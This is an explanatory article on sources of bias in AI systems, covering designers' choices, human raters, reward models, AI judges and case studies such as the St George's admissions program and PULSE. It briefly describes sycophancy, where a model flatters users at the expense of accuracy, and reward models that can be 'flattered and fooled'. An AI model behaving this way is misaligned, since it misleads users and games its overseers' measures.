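# Sources of bias in AI systems beyond training data: designers, trainers, supervisors and AI judges

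## What bias means and where human judgement enters an AI system

An AI system is biased when it systematically errs in one direction, treats one group of people worse than another, or leans to one side of a question on which people disagree. The most common explanation is the data the system learned from. But people also label that data, write and rate answers for the model to imitate, write its rules and check its work after release, and AI models now do a good part of this work. All of these people and models are supervisors in a broad sense, because their judgement shapes the system and can pass their own biases on to it.

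### The St George's admissions program

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, set out to automate the first screening of applications. Three-quarters of applicants were rejected at this stage on their written forms alone, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, and about 70 per cent of the rest later received an offer, so the screening decided most cases. Franglen studied how he and his fellow assessors chose and wrote a program to mimic them. He hoped it would save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. The *British Medical Journal* editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

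The application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and marked applicants down accordingly. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered this by accident in November 1986, when he saw an administrator, William Evans, entering applications. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking Evans to enter a candidate as male and Caucasian. The candidate scored 19, which meant an interview. When the same form was changed to female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point gap is consistent with the penalties IEEE Spectrum reports, which were 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman.

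Collier and the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke went to the Commission for Racial Equality, the body that then enforced Britain's race-relations law. In 1986 the two had also published evidence of discrimination in selection across London's medical schools, according to City St George's *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych*. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and the school accepted the finding of bias, according to a minister's answer in Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988). As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

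Lowry and Macpherson insisted that Franglen's software added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". By their account, the fault lay in the selectors' past decisions, which served as the program's data. But somebody also had to write the rule that turned a surname into a race, and several people had the chance to stop it. Collier recalls that a senior committee reviewed the program before its formal adoption and saw nothing wrong, and that when Evans raised the alarm in 1984, his line manager told him to keep the matter confidential. The commission criticised the fact that many staff had no idea what the program contained and that those who did know failed to report it.

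About 12 per cent of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, so selectors elsewhere may well have been more biased. St George's differed in that its selectors' habits were built into a program, so anyone with access could run the same form twice with one detail changed and compare the results.

### Three meanings of one word

Franglen's program did well when judged by its agreement with the selectors, but its treatment of applicants broke the law. These two judgements depend on different senses of "bias", and many arguments about AI go wrong because each side is using the word in a different sense.

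In statistics, bias is consistent error in one direction from a value that can be checked. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, contrast it with random error, which balances out on average. Software that guesses sex from facial measurements is biased in this sense because its guesses can be checked and its errors lean in one direction, frequently mistaking young boys for girls.

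Bias can also mean unfair treatment of a group, as at St George's, which is different from statistical error. American courts divide it into disparate treatment, where someone fares worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral harms one group out of proportion. In hiring, US enforcement agencies generally take it as evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. A system can be accurate and still be unfair in either way. Statistical error and unfairness can also occur together. When a health system uses patients' past medical costs to predict their future need, it badly underestimates the needs of groups with poor access to care, including African Americans, because people who could not get treatment had smaller bills.

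The remaining sense of bias is slant on a contested question. A chatbot that regularly favours one side when users ask about abortion or taxation has a slant, but there is no reference value to measure it against, so whoever measures it must first decide where the middle lies. NIST has met this difficulty with its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the wider guidance to which its work on bias belongs. According to the framework's page, a White House plan of July 2025 instructed the institute to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The administration evidently saw a slant in risk guidance published under its predecessor.

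Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy, does not fit neatly into any of these categories. On a factual question, it produces statistical error in the direction of what the user already believes. On a contested question, it produces a slant that changes direction with the person asking, so the model could look balanced when its answers are averaged over many users.

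### Who judges what, from raw text to released model

Franglen's program needed one programmer and one panel's past decisions. Many more people shape a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots.

People first choose the text a model will learn from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists data acquisition as a separate stage before training, and Schwartz and colleagues point out that people who decide which sources to keep may do so in line with their existing beliefs. In pretraining, the model then learns to predict the next word across this text, which amounts to billions or trillions of examples according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The human judgement so far comes from the developers who selected and filtered the text and, much more diffusely, from the countless people who wrote it for their own purposes. Pretraining produces a base model,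 which contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions.

Everything that follows is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers assemble dialogues in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes, and train the model to continue text of that sort. Someone has to decide what counts as a good answer. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, human trainers wrote roughly 13,000 of these example dialogues. Modern systems often train on millions, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), and these mix human writing with synthetic text from other models. So a model may learn what counts as a good answer partly from other models.

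Next, developers show raters two candidate answers and ask which is better, because it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write down what makes it good. The raters rank answers "according to some criteria" (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026), such as whether an answer is harmful, and the developer normally picks the criteria.

People cannot rate every answer a model gives in training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on thousands of these comparisons until it can predict which answer raters would prefer. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the language model directly from the pairs of preferred and rejected answers,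 without a reward model, but it depends just as much on the raters' choices. Using a reward model adds a further weakness, because its predictions of what raters prefer can be wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this stage of training, warns that such a judge can be "flattered and fooled".

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace raters with an automatic check of whether the answer is correct, and reward the model when the answer passes. According to *What Broke & Why*, builders of reasoning and agent systems often skip preference ratings. Human judgement plays a smaller part here, but people still choose the tasks and write the check. Nobody has a comparable check for whether an answer about immigration is even-handed. That kind of question still goes to raters or to an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers in a person's place.

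Developers also give trainers written guidelines on what counts as a good answer, and some give guidelines to the AI judge or to the model itself. A handful of people at one company may write them, and a single phrase in them can influence a very large number of ratings.

Before release, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Staff choose the tests and decide what counts as a pass. After release, overseers check the system's outputs or can overrule them, as when a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis or an admissions tutor looks at a score. Schwartz and colleagues call it "a problematic assumption" that such a person can oversee the system effectively and objectively. Experts may defer to the output because it looks more objective than their own opinion, or use it to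 disguise biases they already had. Users' behaviour can also influence the next round of training.

### Two classifications of sources

*Bias in Computer Systems*, a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, defines a computer system as biased if it discriminates against some people in favour of others both systematically and unfairly. By this definition, a random glitch is not bias because it is not systematic, and a lender's consistent refusal of people with a record of not paying is not bias because it is not unfair.

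Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias by when it arises. Preexisting bias exists in institutions or individuals' attitudes before the system is built, as when a loan program marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods because the people behind it want to avoid such customers. Technical bias comes from the design. They imagined a database that matches organ donors with patients and lists the candidates screen by screen, so that patients on the first screen are chosen more often. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their society differ from what the designers assumed, as when a bank installs a cash machine with wordy instructions in a district where many people cannot read. Someone who examined only the data would miss the bias in the organ database and the cash machine, because no dataset caused it. They would also miss bias that comes from a designer's own attitudes and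 goes directly into the code.

Schwartz and colleagues instead classify bias by what produces it. Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures that favour some groups over others, and it can arise without conscious prejudice when a majority follows existing rules. Human bias consists of systematic errors in thinking. Because these errors are largely unconscious, Schwartz and colleagues doubt that awareness alone can control them. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative samples and from the way engineers process them. They argue that attempts to fix AI bias focus on how representative the datasets are and how fair the algorithms are, and so address this statistical part while overlooking the rest. In their view, the factors that a data-only account omits begin before there is any data, with who decided that the problem called for AI and who had the power to make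 that decision.

The two schemes classify the St George's case differently. For Friedman and Nissenbaum, it would be almost entirely preexisting bias. Under the NIST scheme, it would be human bias on the selectors' part and systemic bias on the school's, with almost no statistical bias because the program matched its sample so closely.

Neither scheme deals well with trainers. Schwartz and colleagues say that a person who annotates training data may pass on their own perceptions, but their glossary entry for "annotator reporting bias" describes people who rely on automation instead of searching for information themselves. The document dates from March 2022, some months before ChatGPT, when raters were not yet a public topic. Its entry for "inherited bias", which arises when one machine-learning system's output becomes another's input, remains more relevant and fits a model that learns from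 an AI judge.

### Data or judgement?

There are six competing views of where bias in AI systems comes from, though several can be true of the same system. The most familiar is that systems learn society's biases from their data. A rival view is that designers' technical choices add bias that was not in the data. A third view attributes bias to trainers' judgements, and a fourth to the few people who write the rules, whose slant the raters merely apply. A newer view is that AI supervisors pass bias from one model to the next. The last is that bias enters once a system is finished, through the people who oversee and use it.

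Much of the dispute rests on the ambiguity of the word "data", which also affected the public quarrel of 2020 among AI researchers about biased data. When an annotator marks a comment "toxic", or a rater prefers one answer to another, an engineer stores the judgement as a row in a dataset. The row records what a particular person thought, under particular instructions, perhaps in a hurry. If every row counts as data, then trainers' bias is data bias by definition, and the claim that bias comes from data can hardly be false. Even so, collecting more gradings from the same panel at St George's would only have reproduced the panel's bias more exactly.

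It also matters what a rating is supposed to represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes between extension, evidence and authority. Roughly, a rating may extend the developer's own judgement, give evidence about what is true or right, or carry weight because the rater is entitled to a say. A rater who departs from the developer's wishes has made a mistake under the extension model, but under the authority model that departure may be the reason for asking the rater.

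It is more useful to distinguish text that people wrote for their own reasons from judgements that a developer asked for than to call everything judgement, since people wrote the pretraining text too. A developer who doubts the ratings can hire other raters, reword the instructions, or ask the same people again with more time, but can't put a different question to the author of an old forum post.

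## The view that bias comes from the data

Before training, a learning algorithm contains no judgments about people. Training adjusts it until its outputs fit the examples its developers supply, so when the outputs are skewed, the examples are the obvious place to look for the cause. The view that bias comes from the data is popular among AI researchers, as Stinson (2022) observes in *Fuck the Algorithm*. Those who hold it usually add the hopeful claim that data are much easier to correct than people.

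Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook and a winner of the Turing Award, said in December 2019, "Bias in data can be fixed." According to Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019), he was endorsing a New York Times column by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan. Axios called people with this view "bias-fixers" and placed most of the big technology companies among them. Their opponents, the "bias-blockers", thought that AI should not be used at all in some high-stakes decisions.

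In his column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compares two of his own studies of unfair treatment of Black people. In one, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés and found that a white-sounding name raised callbacks by 50 per cent. They spent months faxing résumés and setting up voicemail boxes before they had data to analyse, and they could not tell from an average bias which firms were at fault. The other study examined software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, which has affected roughly 100 million people. The researchers could in effect query the program hundreds of thousands of times to see what it would do with a given patient. They found that removing its bias would more than double the number of Black patients who received help.

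The two biases also differed in how hard they were to repair. Mullainathan's team built a corrected prototype of the health software, and so did its manufacturer. He knew of no comparable fix for hiring managers, since training people about their implicit biases has a modest effect at best. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan similarly argue that algorithms make discrimination easier to detect because they require people to be specific about what they want. Mullainathan added the condition that somebody must store the data used to build and test each algorithm, and a well-funded regulator must employ auditors who can examine it.

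Mullainathan's column is about algorithms, though, whereas LeCun's tweet is about data. The health software judged how sick patients were by how much was spent on their care, and the spending records may have been accurate. Mullainathan traces the problem to the decision to measure sickness by spending, which he calls "a subtle engineering choice". His best example of an easy fix is therefore only partly an example of biased data.

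### The blurred photograph of Barack Obama

The best-known argument over this view began with PULSE, a tool from researchers at Duke University that turns a small blurred photograph of a face into a large sharp one. Many different faces look the same once they are shrunk to a few pixels, so no tool can recover the original from the blur alone. PULSE instead uses a generator, a network that other developers had already trained to draw realistic faces. It searches the faces the generator can draw for the one that most closely matches the blurred photograph when shrunk to the same size. The result is a face that could have produced the blur, but it may look nothing like the person in the photograph.

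On 19 June 2020 a Twitter user released a version that anyone could try. A day later someone gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man's face. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the tweets that followed. "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased," LeCun wrote. He pointed out that the generator had learned mainly from white faces, and predicted that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African.

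Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was sick of this framing: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She knew the effects of unbalanced data, having helped to show that commercial face-analysis software was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. In a conference tutorial that month, she objected that many people in the field asked for more diverse datasets and stopped there. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) quotes her as saying that "you can't ignore social and structural problems". The computer scientist Abeba Birhane had made a similar point to Axios the previous December, citing software that claims to tell a person's sexuality from a photograph. A perfectly balanced set of photographs might make such software equally accurate for every race, but it would still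 be dangerous to the people it was used on.

LeCun answered that he had never said data were the only cause. He listed five: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function (the quantity that training tries to improve) and the way people deploy the system. Engineers used to design features by hand, for example by choosing which measurements of a face a program should use, and their choices introduced bias. Deep learning finds its own features in raw inputs, which in his view "leaves us with data as the primary source of bias". He thought the most efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category of example appears in training. The computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that this took responsibility away from the people who design algorithms. The quarrel lasted about a week and ended when LeCun left Twitter.

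Obama's picture was not an isolated case. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) reports that PULSE changed the apparent race of 76.4 per cent of Black faces, 34.3 per cent of Asian faces and 0.5 per cent of white ones. The tool's developers were unlikely to notice this in their usual test, which used photographs of celebrities, almost 90 per cent of them white. They later added a model card to *PULSE* (2020), warning that bias in this field "may go unnoticed" because that collection is the accepted benchmark.

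Researchers later ran an experiment similar to the one in LeCun's prediction about Senegal. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) trained five sharpening methods on a set of faces balanced across seven racial categories, and again on a subset in which more than 80 per cent of the faces were white. They then tested every version on 200 faces from each category and used a classifier to check whether each sharpened face still appeared to be the same race as the original.

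Balanced data improved every fairness score for every method, but by very different amounts. The method DDRM got race wrong 68 per cent of the time after training on the skewed faces and 36 per cent after training on the balanced ones. PULSE's error rate fell only from 65 to 59 per cent. Posterior Sampling, a method designed with fairness in mind, was wrong about a third of the time in both cases. The skewed collection was less than a quarter the size of the balanced one, so some of the gain may have come from having more pictures.

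The researchers also gave the tools blurs that carried no information about race, which they made by averaging many faces and shrinking the result to 4 by 4 pixels. With skewed training data, PULSE turned nearly all of these into white faces. With balanced data, it produced no white faces, and the classifier labelled almost all its outputs Southeast Asian or Latino. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) reports a similar result with animals. Although its generator was trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, PULSE made errors on almost all the cats and relatively few of the dogs.

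LeCun was right that different data would change which faces the tool favoured. His remedy of changing the data worked well for DDRM but badly for PULSE, the system he was discussing.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

A single tool can't show how much bias comes from data in general. In a better test, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) gave about 400 machine-learning engineers the same job and varied their data at random to see whether the bias depended on the data or the engineer.

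Around 80 per cent of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was a graded assignment. The others were more experienced freelancers whom the researchers hired online. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's performance in mathematics from the kind of biographical details that appear on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data, which produced 8.2 million predictions in total. All of them had taken a standardised numeracy test in an OECD survey of adult skills, so the researchers could compare each prediction with a real score.

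The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups. The control group received skewed training data, which *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the registered plan for the trial, calls a "dataset of convenience". The people in it fitted the stereotype of who is good at mathematics, so the data was skewed against women. A program trained on such data will tend to treat being a woman as a sign of a low score, even for women who are good at mathematics. A second group received representative data. The other two groups received the skewed data as well, but one also got a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the other got the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative samples. Within every group, the researchers also varied the rewards for accurate predictions.

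The researchers used the test scores to measure bias as statistical error. To measure unfair treatment, they had every engineer's program assess pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, much as Collier had done with one application form at St George's.

Cowgill and colleagues found that biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. Unexpectedly, a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to rewards when their data were good. The paper's economic explanation is that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are better, so people are more willing to put it in.

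Reminders made the predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs turned out worse than those of engineers who had only had the reminder. This gives some support to the claim that data is easier to fix than people, at least when people are only given a document to read.

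The researchers also looked for bias that came from the engineers. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a psychological test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased code. But errors were correlated within demographic groups, especially by gender. Two men's programs were more likely to be wrong about the same candidates than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the programs of a mixed pair cancelled out more of the errors. A mixed team could therefore produce better predictions even though its members were no less biased than anyone else.

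It is hard to judge how well the results support "mostly", because the four-page paper that reports them gives no figure for the amount of bias in any arm. Cowgill and colleagues put the full analysis in a 44-page working paper in 2020. Cowgill's CV (2026) lists a version in conference proceedings but no later journal article.

The finding about engineers' backgrounds is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The study compared engineers with one another, so it would miss any bias they all shared. Only about 5 per cent of them were Black or Latino, so it provides little evidence about those groups. The researchers had already made several decisions through which a designer could introduce bias, including what to predict and which data to supply. In an ordinary project, someone on the team makes these decisions, and chooses a dataset because it is convenient.

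### When the target is an opinion

The experiment worked because everyone in it had a test score. Better data meant a more representative sample of the population, and anyone could check whether a program's predictions had become more accurate. Much of a chatbot's training has no comparable measure to check against. For example, a program asked to predict how offensive a joke is could only predict what somebody thinks of it.

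A dataset of jokes can be skewed because it contains too many jokes of one kind, or because annotators labelled some jokes too harshly or too leniently. Cowgill and colleagues varied only which people were in the training data and did not change their scores. Their result is good evidence about unrepresentative samples, but it cannot show what happens when the labels are biased.

The same problem affects the finding about mixed teams. Averaging men's and women's programs helped because their errors fell in different directions from a known score. Averaging two groups' opinions of a joke also gives a number in between, but without a known score there is no way to tell whether that number is closer to the truth.

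### Are ratings just more data?

A defender of the data view can reply that ratings are data too, so skewed ratings are skewed data and LeCun's sentence still holds. This is correct as a description of the engineering. Ratings would fall under two of the causes on his list, because in RLHF they are first used as data to train the reward model, whose scores then serve as the objective for the language model.

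There is also evidence that algorithms can learn from biased human decisions without inheriting all of the bias. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, models a recruiter who can interview only one of two candidates. Candidate 1 is more likely to pass than candidate 0, so p₁ > p₀. The recruiter earns a reward r if the chosen candidate passes, but has a bias worth b in favour of candidate 0, and is also swayed by random influences η, such as the weather or a sports result. The recruiter picks the better candidate only if

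r·p₁ + η > r·p₀ + b, which is the same as η > b − r(p₁ − p₀).

If η varies a lot, the records include a fair number of interviews with candidates the recruiter would normally have passed over, and an algorithm can learn from the results that these people do well. If the recruiter is consistent, there are hardly any such interviews, and the algorithm reproduces the bias or makes it worse. Franglen hoped his program would remove inconsistency between assessors, but in this model that inconsistency makes it possible to correct their bias.

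Cowgill tested the idea at a large company hiring software engineers, where an algorithm overrode the human screeners in randomly chosen cases. Candidates whom only the algorithm would have picked were 14 per cent more likely to pass a double-blind interview and receive an offer than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners would have picked. The gains came from candidates with less conventional backgrounds, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral.

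This is probably the best case for treating human judgements as ordinary data, but it depends on the system having something other than those judgements to learn from. Cowgill's algorithm learned who passed the interview, and its training records did not include the recruiter's choice of whom to interview. Franglen's program copied the selectors' gradings, which gave it no evidence about who would make a good doctor, however inconsistent the selectors were. A reward model has the same problem when it learns which of two answers a rater preferred but never learns whether the rater was right. Cowgill argues that enough noise can also counteract bias in how people grade outcomes, but he describes the conditions for completely eliminating bias as extreme.

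If ratings count as data, it is also much less true that data are easy to fix. Mullainathan contrasted software, which a company can update, with people, whose minds are hard to change. A developer with skewed ratings has to get new ones from people or decide whose ratings should count for more. LeCun's remedy of including each category equally often is simple enough for faces sorted into racial categories. But for opinions about abortion, the developer would have to choose whether to balance raters by party, religion or country, and each choice could give the model a different slant.

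The experiment also does not support this reply. Cowgill and colleagues set out to compare biased data with biased people. If people's judgements count as data, the finding that bias came mostly from data does not show whether people were the cause.

Mullainathan's argument about detection holds up much better. A developer can give a reward model two answers that differ only in a person's name, compare the scores, and repeat this thousands of times, which nobody could do with a human rater because the rater would tire. If the scores differ, the model is treating the names unequally, whether it learned to do so from the raters or from earlier training text.

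## The view that designers' technical choices add bias of their own

Once developers have the data, they must still decide what the system should predict, which errors matter most, how long to train it and how far to shrink it afterwards. Each decision can favour one group of people over another, even if nobody on the team was thinking about groups. If that is right, a developer with excellent data could still build an unfair system.

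Many AI researchers think this claim is confused, because algorithms are mathematics and mathematics can't be biased. Stinson replies that the two sides mean different things by "algorithm". Defenders of algorithms mean bare logic and arithmetic, which obviously can't be biased, while critics mean a whole decision system that obviously can be, including the police force or company that runs it. Stinson prefers a sense in between, common in computer science, in which an algorithm is a finite set of rules for a specific task, so the same rules may be harmless for one task and unfair for another.

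Sorting people alphabetically can add bias even when the data are correct. Alphabetical order is a fair way to divide people into queues at a conference registration desk, but a rule that serves people in that order can disadvantage one racial group. In US census data from 2000, 6.8 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander people had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of white people. In 2020 school boards in the Toronto area sorted online pupils into virtual classes by surname and then failed to hire enough teachers in time. The classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late, and the overwhelming majority of the pupils whose names began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. Yann LeCun's recommendation to correct the data would not have helped here, because the surnames were already correct.

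Stinson's other example is the grading of A-levels, the exams that decide university places in much of the UK. They were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, and officials used a model to bring teachers' grades into line with earlier years. The model tied each pupil's grade closely to the school's past results. If nobody at a school had ever earned an A*, the top grade, the model could not award one to any pupil there, however good. By Stinson's account, private schools gained on average while state schools in poor neighbourhoods lost, and some pupils fell from an A* to a C. Protests forced the government to abandon the grades.

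The data were about as good as such data get. They covered every school, and standardised exams are arguably less biased than teachers' opinions. Stinson thinks it was reasonable to take a school's history into account, but that history had too much weight in an individual's grade. A model like this could reproduce every school's usual results quite accurately and still be unfair to the pupils, because a grade is supposed to describe one person's work.

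Stinson also separates the location of a bias from responsibility for it, since a model itself can be biased even if its programmers meant well and did nothing wrong. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, Stinson calls designers reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they overlook a risk they should have noticed. The Toronto boards are a borderline case because it is hard to say whether they should have foreseen the delay and its effect. As for location, *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) lists more than forty possible sources of error across six stages of a project, from reading earlier work to publishing the results.

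*Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (Hooker, 2021) makes the more practical argument that changing a model's design can be less of a burden than collecting comprehensive data. Rebalancing a dataset works only if the developer knows in advance which sensitive features cause the harm, and has complete labels for those features and for everything that could stand in for them. Developers rarely have either. Hooker discusses design choices including the length of training and the use of differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person, usually by adding noise during training. Networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping training early can leave a small group poorly served. Noise can also obscure a pattern that appears in only a few records.

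### Choosing what to predict

A program can only predict something that somebody has recorded, so its designers often need a stand-in for what they want to know. The US health software that Mullainathan compared with biased employers used medical costs as the stand-in. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, had access to the software's scores and inputs and to patients' later medical records, which outside researchers rarely get for a commercial product.

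The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score without using race as an input, and the hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for a programme of extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

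Judged by its own target, however, the software was nearly unbiased. A score R is calibrated between two groups for an outcome Y if people with the same score have the same average outcome:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white].

This was roughly true when Y was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. It was false when Y was illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including barriers that come with poverty and lower trust in doctors. Because of the gap, an accurate prediction of cost will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

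To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Another experiment tests the designers' choice more directly than that simulation does. The researchers trained new predictors on the same patients' records, again without race, and changed only the target. When the target was total cost, 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group was Black, compared with 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The illness predictor was modestly worse at predicting cost. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, compared with 16.5 per cent for those the cost predictor ranked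 highest.

Predicting cost was a conventional choice, made without malice. The programme was partly meant to save money, sicker patients usually do cost more, and an actuarial review of ten widely used tools had judged all ten by how well they predicted cost. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer's corrected prototype predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

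### How a model can exaggerate its data

Suppose that 67 per cent of the pictures of people cooking show a woman, and a model must name the cook's sex without any other clue. If it answers "woman" for a share q of the pictures, its expected accuracy is

0.67q + 0.33(1 − q) = 0.33 + 0.34q.

A model that answered "woman" 67 per cent of the time, matching the proportion in its data, would be right about 56 per cent of the time. It would be most accurate if it answered "woman" every time. It would then be right for 67 per cent of the pictures, but a two-thirds majority in the data would become unanimity in the output. Researchers call this bias amplification. It follows from the instruction to be right as often as possible, which most designers would regard as neutral.

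Real pictures do contain clues, so the effect is usually smaller. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to recognise activities and the people doing them. Women were 67 per cent of the cooks in its training pictures and 84 per cent in its predictions. Across all activities, the average exaggeration was only five percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. The average was 7.2 points for activities in which one sex already made up at least 70 per cent. Without changing the training pictures, the researchers then added a rule that the predictions as a whole should keep roughly the training data's balance of men and women for each activity. This cut the exaggeration by 40.5 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy.

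The measure Zhao and colleagues used can record an increase in bias as a reduction, though. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) illustrates this with a picture collection that contains about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56 per cent of its pictures of ovens, so the 2017 measure treats ovens as a male object, even though this percentage is well below men's share of the whole collection. The paper describes a model that predicted even fewer men with ovens. The model had strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

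Balancing the data may not help much either. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) removed pictures until men and women appeared equally often with every activity. They then trained a separate network to predict the sex of the person in a picture from the activity labels alone. Its accuracy was 68 per cent on the original data and 54 per cent on the balanced data, close to chance. When the network used the activity model's outputs instead, its accuracy was 77 per cent before balancing and 75 per cent after. Part of the gap between 54 and 75 per cent may come from the method, because the outputs were graded scores, which hold more information than yes-or-no labels.

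Wang and colleagues suspect that the model relied on things in the pictures that nobody had labelled. For instance, if children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking, and children appear more often with women. This gives the data view some support, since the pictures were still uneven in ways the researchers had not counted. But Hooker's point also applies, because nobody can balance a feature without knowing that it matters.

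Design also affects how much a model amplifies bias. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) found in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* that amplification varied with a model's capacity and overconfidence and changed considerably during training. It occurred mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the thing the model was supposed to identify. For example, a model that can tell women from men more easily than cooking from washing up may use a person's gender as a clue to the activity.

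These experiments all used image classifiers from before 2023. For language models, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that studies typically find stronger biases in the output than in the training data or the people who produced that data, and that many of these biases are growing with each generation of models. This claim is broader than the one about cooking pictures, and majority guessing may not be the cause. Newer models go through more post-training, so a growing bias could come from raters or AI judges.

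In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), two language models began to write longer answers, with more bold text and paragraph breaks, when an ordinary reward model chose which answers they should imitate. The researchers then adjusted the activity of particular neurons in the reward model as it scored answers, without collecting new ratings. In their examples the exaggeration mostly disappeared, with one model going from five paragraphs to six and the other not changing. This bias towards a style of writing has little to do with unfair treatment, but it shows how a small preference in a scoring system can grow when another model is trained on its scores.

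### When the cheapest result is unequal

An advertising system may treat men and women differently without predicting anything about their abilities. In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied an advert for careers in science and technology that ran on Facebook in 191 countries. The advert was meant to reach men and women alike, but about 20 per cent more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click, so a lack of interest among women does not explain the gap.

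The careers ad reached more men because ads cost more to show to women. Advertisers bid against each other to appear on a person's screen, and they bid more for women, especially younger ones, whom many retailers want to reach. A system designed to get the most views per dollar will therefore buy more views from men. If a man's view costs 10 cents and a woman's 12, $100 buys 1,000 views from men alone, but only about 909 if half must come from women. Even a fair-minded careers advertiser could get an unequal audience, because other companies' bids had set the prices.

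Stinson describes a similar choice at YouTube, which designed its recommendation system to increase watch time and clicks when it could have aimed for users' satisfaction or the reliability of sources. Critics have blamed this choice for steering viewers towards more extreme videos. Stinson found no evidence that the designers expected this effect, and engagement may have looked like a reasonable stand-in for satisfaction at the time.

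### Shrinking a finished model

Large models are expensive to run, so developers often compress them after training. One method, pruning, removes connections that seem to matter little. Another, quantization, stores the model's numbers less precisely. A number stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values, so the rounding is heavy.

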